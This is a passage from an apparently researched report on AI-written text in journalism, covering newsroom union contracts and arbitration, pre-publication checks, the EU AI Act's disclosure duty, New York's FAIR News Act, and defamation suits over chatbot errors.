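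| *Centre Daily Times*, August 2026 | Journalists may withhold bylines from AI-assisted stories without penalty |
| *Seattle Times*, in talks as of September 2026 | AI will not interview sources or write stories |

Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026) and Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s Post-Layoff Future* describe the McClatchy terms. The discipline clause is fair when the company runs the tool and the reporter can't control the result. If it also protected a reporter who pasted a chatbot's quotation into a story without checking it, reporters would have less reason to be careful.

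The Politico contract produced one of the first American labour rulings on AI in journalism. Politico introduced two AI products without notifying the union. One posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate at the top of the homepage, and the other was the report-builder that described an imaginary guild's lobbying. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that both breached the contract. According to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he noted that nobody had edited the summaries or corrected their factual errors, and that the 500-word reports cited journalists' work but contained "glaring errors". According to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*, Politico agreed in May 2026 to shut down the report-builder and not to bring back the summaries.

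These accounts come from the winning side. The arbitrator wrote that AI "as used in these instances" could not match human accuracy, but he was judging two unedited products under one contract and did not measure error rates. The case shows that a contract can be used to get a faulty product taken off a site, though about 21 months passed between the first grievances and the agreement.

Contracts also leave gaps. In September 2026 McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised workers at 17 publications. Ariane Lange, a reporter at the *Sacramento Bee*, pointed out that her contract says only that AI cannot "directly" lead to layoffs. Bryan Clark, a columnist who lost his job at the *Idaho Statesman*, said the union would go to arbitration if the company tried to replace the missing work with AI. Kaste (2026) reports in *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections* that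 the union at the *Seattle Times* wanted protection for copy editors and photographers, whom the company's offer left out.

Beginning in October, journalists at two Ohio papers withheld their bylines for 14 days, including the November election, to protest against DeeperDive, a chatbot that USA TODAY Co., formerly Gannett, had added to its sites. The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026) says that the chatbot once gave a reporter's name instead of the name of the murder suspect the reporter was writing about. The company's own standards require a "human in the loop" before publication. Editors can't review the chatbot's answers before readers see them, because it writes a new one each time a reader asks, so the company has to change either the chatbot or the standard. Reuters staff authorised a strike in November, partly over AI protections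 (Culpepper, 2026, *Reuters journalists authorize strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages*).

Press councils can act for people outside the newsroom, including those whom an article misquotes. In November 2026, Norway's press council held *Nettavisen* responsible for a quotation that an AI tool had invented. Councils mostly respond to complaints after publication, and their main penalty is a published criticism. International codes have even less force. Under the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which Reporters Without Borders and partner organisations published in 2023, outlets are accountable for everything they publish and should disclose significant uses of AI, but nobody can punish a breach.

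### Checks before publication

The simplest check on a contributor is to ask, before editing starts, which AI tools they used and for what. Editors can ask this on a short form that also states the rules, though it would not stop someone who lies. Such a form might have prevented the disputes at Crikey and *The Sydney Morning Herald*, where the contributors apparently did not know the rules.

Editors can guard against fraud by checking writers' identities and sources. Payment details exposed two invented writers after publication, so an editor could ask for these details before accepting a first article. The editor could then contact someone the writer quotes, using contact details found independently. When *The Grind*, a Toronto magazine, questioned several writers in 2025, some supplied fake phone numbers and addresses for the people they had supposedly interviewed. The magazine had to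 delay its issue, and it now vets new writers and checks facts earlier. These checks also slow down honest newcomers, but that is much better for them than being turned away.

A log for staff could record the tool, the request, the output and the document the output was based on. It would not prevent errors, but staff could use it to trace where one entered, which the American audit could not do, and to find other stories that used the same tool. Reporters would need to keep confidential sources out of it. At Reuters, a committee under the editor-in-chief reviews AI tools every month and can switch one off, which is more useful when someone can list the stories affected.

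Some tools attach a passage from the source to each claim. If this cut the time per claim from four minutes to one, checking 30 claims would take half an hour instead of two hours. But someone still has to read each passage to see whether it supports the claim. NotebookLM, which cites passages, still made some unsupported statements in the TikTok test. Automatic fact-checking can't yet replace that reading at Axios. Eileen O'Reilly, the outlet's head of standards, said in July 2026 that its tool missed some errors and flagged some correct statements.

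Editors disagree about detectors. *The Grind* adopted one after its experience, while Kevin Edwards of the *Mississippi Free Press* considers them unreliable. Two detectors failed to flag *Wired*'s fabricated feature, and even a correct flag doesn't show whether the facts are right. A flag is still a good reason to ask for notes, recordings and earlier drafts. A writer who did the reporting can usually produce them, even if a model polished the prose.

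## What the law requires and who is liable

Since August 2, 2026, European Union law has required publishers with readers in the EU to disclose some AI-written text. New York's legislature has also passed a disclosure rule for news. Both rules depend on how a text was made, not on whether it is accurate, so someone harmed by a false story has to rely on older law, mainly defamation.

### The European duty to disclose

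Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, anyone who uses an AI system to generate or manipulate text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must tell readers that they did so. The requirement does not apply if a person reviewed the text or an editor had control of it, and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, dated July 20, 2026, explain these terms. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. They interpret public interest broadly, to include politics, the courts, public health, and scientific or cultural developments that people might debate. Examples that count include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, and a lifestyle site's comparison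 of diets for a disease, if AI altered parts of it. Fantasy novels and most advertisements do not count.

The duty also doesn't cover news summaries that a chatbot writes for one user, like the answers European broadcasters tested in 2025, since nobody has published them. Chatbot companies have a separate duty to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system, but knowing this doesn't help anyone judge whether an answer is right.

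The duty falls on the "deployer", the person or organisation that decides to use the AI system and how to use it. For a story by a newspaper's own staff, the deployer is the newspaper, not the individual journalist. A company outside the EU has the same duty if it foresees readers there. A site that only passes on AI text made by others does not have this duty.

Readers must be able to see the label without a special tool when they first see the text. A notice in the terms of use is not enough. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

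Article 50(2) separately requires companies that provide AI systems, such as OpenAI, to mark the output in a form that software can read, so that others can detect it as AI-generated. The EU postponed this duty to December 2, 2026 for systems on the market before August 2. A newspaper's readers won't see such a mark, so it can't replace the label. A publisher that builds its own text generator can have both duties.

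The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on June 10, has separate parts for the two duties. It offers publishers guidance on designing and placing labels, and an optional EU icon in three versions. Signing is meant to make compliance easier to demonstrate, since the authorities will mainly check whether signatories keep to the code.

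### What counts as review

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the exception requires a reviewer who knows the subject and examines the substance of the text, which means at least checking the facts. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief has and uses the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. A quick look or a spelling correction does not qualify, nor does having an editorial policy or getting a second AI system to review the text.

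The exception no longer applies if someone uses AI to make a substantive change after an editor has signed off. A newsroom that has a chatbot shorten an approved article to fit the page would have to either label it or have a person review it again.

The publisher must also make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. This information may appear in a website's terms and conditions, although a label may not. Under the guidelines, publishers can rely on their existing professional standards to show that a review took place. The guidelines don't require a log of each review, but a publisher without records would find it hard to prove that an editor had checked a particular story.

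The exception requires a proper review, but the review need not catch every error. A publisher could check an AI draft conscientiously, miss a wrong figure and still have no duty to label the story.

### New York's FAIR News Act

New York's bill has no exception for reviewed content. The final text of the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) covers news content that was "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI and that people can read, watch or hear in the state. Such content must carry a conspicuous notice at the top of the page. The bill also covers weather, traffic, sports and entertainment, some of which may fall outside the European duty.

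The bill does not define "substantially", but its Senate sponsor, Patricia Fahy, said during the debate that spell check doesn't count, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). It is also unclear who must add the notice, because the sentence that requires it puts the duty on the content itself: "any news media content" shall "imprint" the notice. A newspaper that prints a supplier's AI-written supplement could not tell from this sentence whether it or the supplier must add the notice.

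The final bill creates no duties towards staff, although its opening still refers to protecting "human news work". The original version, which the New York State Senate printed in July 2025, would have required employers to tell staff how they used AI, and to have someone with the authority to reject AI content review it before publication. It would also have prohibited AI use that led to job losses. The legislature removed all these provisions before the vote.

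The law kept an exception for content eligible for copyright registration, which could cover most of what newsrooms publish. Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, explains that work generated entirely by AI gets no copyright in the United States because it has no human author. But the US Copyright Office holds that a work as a whole can still be protected if its author used AI as a tool or included some AI-generated material. The New York State Broadcasters Association concludes in its *NY Legislative Update* that the law's practical effect "may be minimal".

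The exception also gives publishers a reason to avoid the label. Since the bill requires a label only on text that isn't eligible for copyright, a label suggests that the publisher has no copyright in the text and that a rival site could reprint it.

The state attorney general would enforce the law and could issue subpoenas. A court could order a publisher to stop breaking the law and impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The bill doesn't specify whether each unlabelled article is a separate offence. If so, 100 unlabelled articles would cost a publisher $496,000.

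The bill passed in early June 2026, by 53 votes to 7 in the Senate and with one vote against in the Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to sign or veto it. It was still awaiting her decision on October 1, according to the R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), and she does not appear to have acted on it by early December. If she signed it on December 31, the law would take effect on March 1, 2027.

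In November, Hochul vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users that their output may be inaccurate. It too had passed almost unanimously (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Hochul objected that it applied to all generative AI systems "regardless of context" and might raise constitutional problems. The FAIR News Act covers only news media, but the constitution strongly protects news organisations, so it could raise the same constitutional concern. In June, the Post-Journal thought Hochul would probably sign the Act because she had already approved a disclosure law for AI-generated performers in advertisements, but the veto makes that less certain.

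### Three examples

The table applies both laws to three texts about a town's budget. The paper that publishes them has readers in both places and names an editor who holds editorial responsibility.

| Text | European duty | New York's bill, if it becomes law |
|---|---|---|
| A language model turns council minutes into a story, and nobody reads it before publication | Label | Label |
| A model drafts a story from a reporter's notes, and an editor checks the facts | No label | Depends on how much of the text a person wrote |
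| A columnist has a model cut a 3,000-word draft to 800 words, and the paper checks and edits the result | No label | Probably no label |

The first story needs a label in the EU even though the paper names a responsible editor, because the exception also requires a review. In New York it needs one because no person contributed any of the wording. A story from a template program like the one behind the Associated Press's earnings stories would not need a label in either place, because New York's definition covers only generative models and the AI Act excludes software that just follows rules written by people.

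In the second example, suppose the editor confirms all 30 factual claims and finds nothing to change. This is the review that the European exception requires. In New York the story may still need a label, because checking facts doesn't make anyone the author of the sentences. Suppose another editor rewrites half the draft without checking any facts. The rewriting would probably make the story eligible for copyright, so it would need no label in New York, but it would need one in the EU. The European rule is better for readers here, because rewriting a story may not protect them from errors as a fact-check does.

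The third example resembles Ricardo Hausmann's AI-condensed column in the *Financial Times*. The European guidelines treat an AI summary of a human-written article as AI-generated, so the columnist's authorship doesn't remove the duty. The columnist, not the paper, decided to use AI and is probably the deployer. But the paper's editors received the text after it was condensed, so if they reviewed it properly, that would meet the first condition for the exception, and the paper's editorial responsibility would meet the second. The guidelines don't require the editors to know that AI was involved. In New York, the 800 words would probably still contain enough of the columnist's expression to qualify for copyright. A paper that wanted its readers to know about the AI would have to tell them voluntarily, as the *Financial Times* did.

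### Objections to the two laws

Critics of the European exception can point out that it exempts most newsroom text from the labelling duty, since most publishers say that a person reviews AI-assisted work. Suppose that 9.1 percent of articles are partly or wholly AI-written, as in the American audit, and that publishers properly review nine in ten of these. Only about 0.9 percent of all articles would then need a label. The chance that an unlabelled article was partly or wholly AI-written would fall only from 9.1 to 8.3 percent, so readers could infer very little from a missing label.

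If publishers comply, the label identifies text that nobody checked properly, which matters more to a reader than whether a model drafted it. The exception for reviewed text also gives publishers a reason to check AI drafts, particularly if they expect to lose some of their readers' trust by using a label. But a publisher can claim that it reviewed everything, and an outsider usually can't tell whether it did. Some of the sites that invented contributors also claimed human review.

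China's rules, in force since September 2025, are closer to what people expect from an AI label. AI services must add a visible label to generated text that could mislead the public, as well as a hidden one in the file's data. Platforms must look for the hidden label, and people who post AI-generated content must declare it. Editorial review does not exempt text from these rules. A service may supply text without the visible label to a user who asks for it and accepts the duty to label it, but the service must then keep records for at least six months. Readers can learn more about the use of AI under these rules, but the label does not show whether anyone checked the article before it was published.

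In the United States, the main objection is that the government would be telling the press what to print. Calvert cites *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the 1974 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. Calvert expects courts to apply their strictest test to the FAIR News Act. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that disclosure rules for advertisements are a poor precedent, because commercial speech has less protection than editorial speech.

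The comparison with *Tornillo* isn't exact, because having to print a factual sentence about how an article was made intrudes less on a newspaper than having to print a column by a hostile politician. Rottman also fears that courts could halt publication, but the text only lets them stop a violation, which a publisher could presumably end by adding the label. The subpoena power is a better reason for concern. To find out whether AI "substantially" composed a story, the attorney general would have to investigate how reporters worked, and the story might be about the attorney general. The copyright exception doesn't prevent this, because an official may have to investigate a story to decide whether the exception applies.

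The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that small newsrooms would suffer most because they could not afford legal advice on every article and might label everything or give up AI tools. Both this argument and the broadcasters' view that the law would have little effect could be right, since few stories might need a label but many editors might still worry about which ones do.

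The act would not enforce publishers' own AI guidelines, although supporters such as Jon Schleuss, the NewsGuild's president, expect it to. A publisher could break its own promise of human review without violating the act, as long as it added the label. The July 2025 version, which required human review, would have done more to address Schleuss's concern. The NewsGuild of New York (2026) calls the final bill "an important first step".

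The New York State Broadcasters Association's more basic objection is that the bill "imposes liability based on the tools used", not on whether the story is true. The bill would make it illegal to publish an accurate AI-written weather report without a label, but not to publish a false report written by a person. On this view, the important safeguard is that publishers are responsible for everything they publish, whether a person or AI wrote it.

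Editorial responsibility matters more than a label when a story harms someone, because it gives that person somebody to hold to account. But many errors cause no harm that the law recognises. Nobody could sue for defamation over a reading list of books that don't exist, for example. For such errors, a duty to check the text or admit that nobody did gives readers some protection that responsibility alone does not. The European rule combines editorial responsibility with this duty, so it is the better model, provided that authorities are willing to ask publishers for evidence of review.

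### False statements about people

An AI label does not excuse a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In American law, a person who sues for defamation must generally show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else, and was at fault. Private people usually have to show that the defendant was careless, while public officials and public figures must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true.

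A newspaper that prints a chatbot's invention is treated as having made the statement itself, so blaming the chatbot is no defence. A court could easily find a reporter careless for copying an invented accusation against a private person without checking it. A politician would have a harder case against a reporter who sincerely trusted the tool. The newspaper would be in a worse position if its editors knew that the tool often invented accusations and had ignored a specific reason to doubt this one. English law is less favourable to publishers. Once a claimant has shown serious harm to their reputation, the publisher usually has to prove that the statement was true or find another defence.

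Invented quotations don't automatically lead to liability. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court decided that even deliberately changing a speaker's words doesn't make a quotation false for the purposes of defamation law unless it materially changes the meaning. A fair paraphrase in quotation marks breaks the rules of journalism but would rarely support a defamation claim, while an invented confession could.

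People have also sued the companies that make AI systems. *Walters v. OpenAI* began in 2023, when Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT produced a false summary in which the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Riehl soon found that the claim was false and never published it.

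A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him that it could be wrong and he had the means to check. Walters had also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted he had suffered no actual loss. The ruling leaves open whether OpenAI would be liable if readers believed a false answer and acted on it.

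*Wolf River Electric v. Google* is closer to that situation. Wolf River, a Minnesota solar company, sued in 2025 because Google's AI summaries said that the state's attorney general was suing it over its sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. The company says that customers cancelled contracts after reading the claim, and it is seeking more than $100 million. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether Google was liable.

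| | Walters | Wolf River |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the statement | One editor, who checked it | People searching for the company on Google |
| Claimed loss | None | Cancelled contracts |
| Result | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | No ruling on liability by the end of 2025 |

Wolf River could still lose, since it must show that Google was at fault and that the summaries caused the cancellations. But Google would find it harder to argue that nobody believed the statement, because people searching for a contractor have less reason to check the answer than an editor with the lawsuit in front of him.

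Warnings about accuracy can also protect the company that gives them. The notice in the bill Hochul vetoed would have reminded users to be careful, but it could have helped AI companies defend themselves as OpenAI did. The same warning could hurt a newspaper. If Riehl had published ChatGPT's claim without checking it, Walters could have sued Riehl's website and cited the warning as evidence that Riehl should have known the claim might be false.
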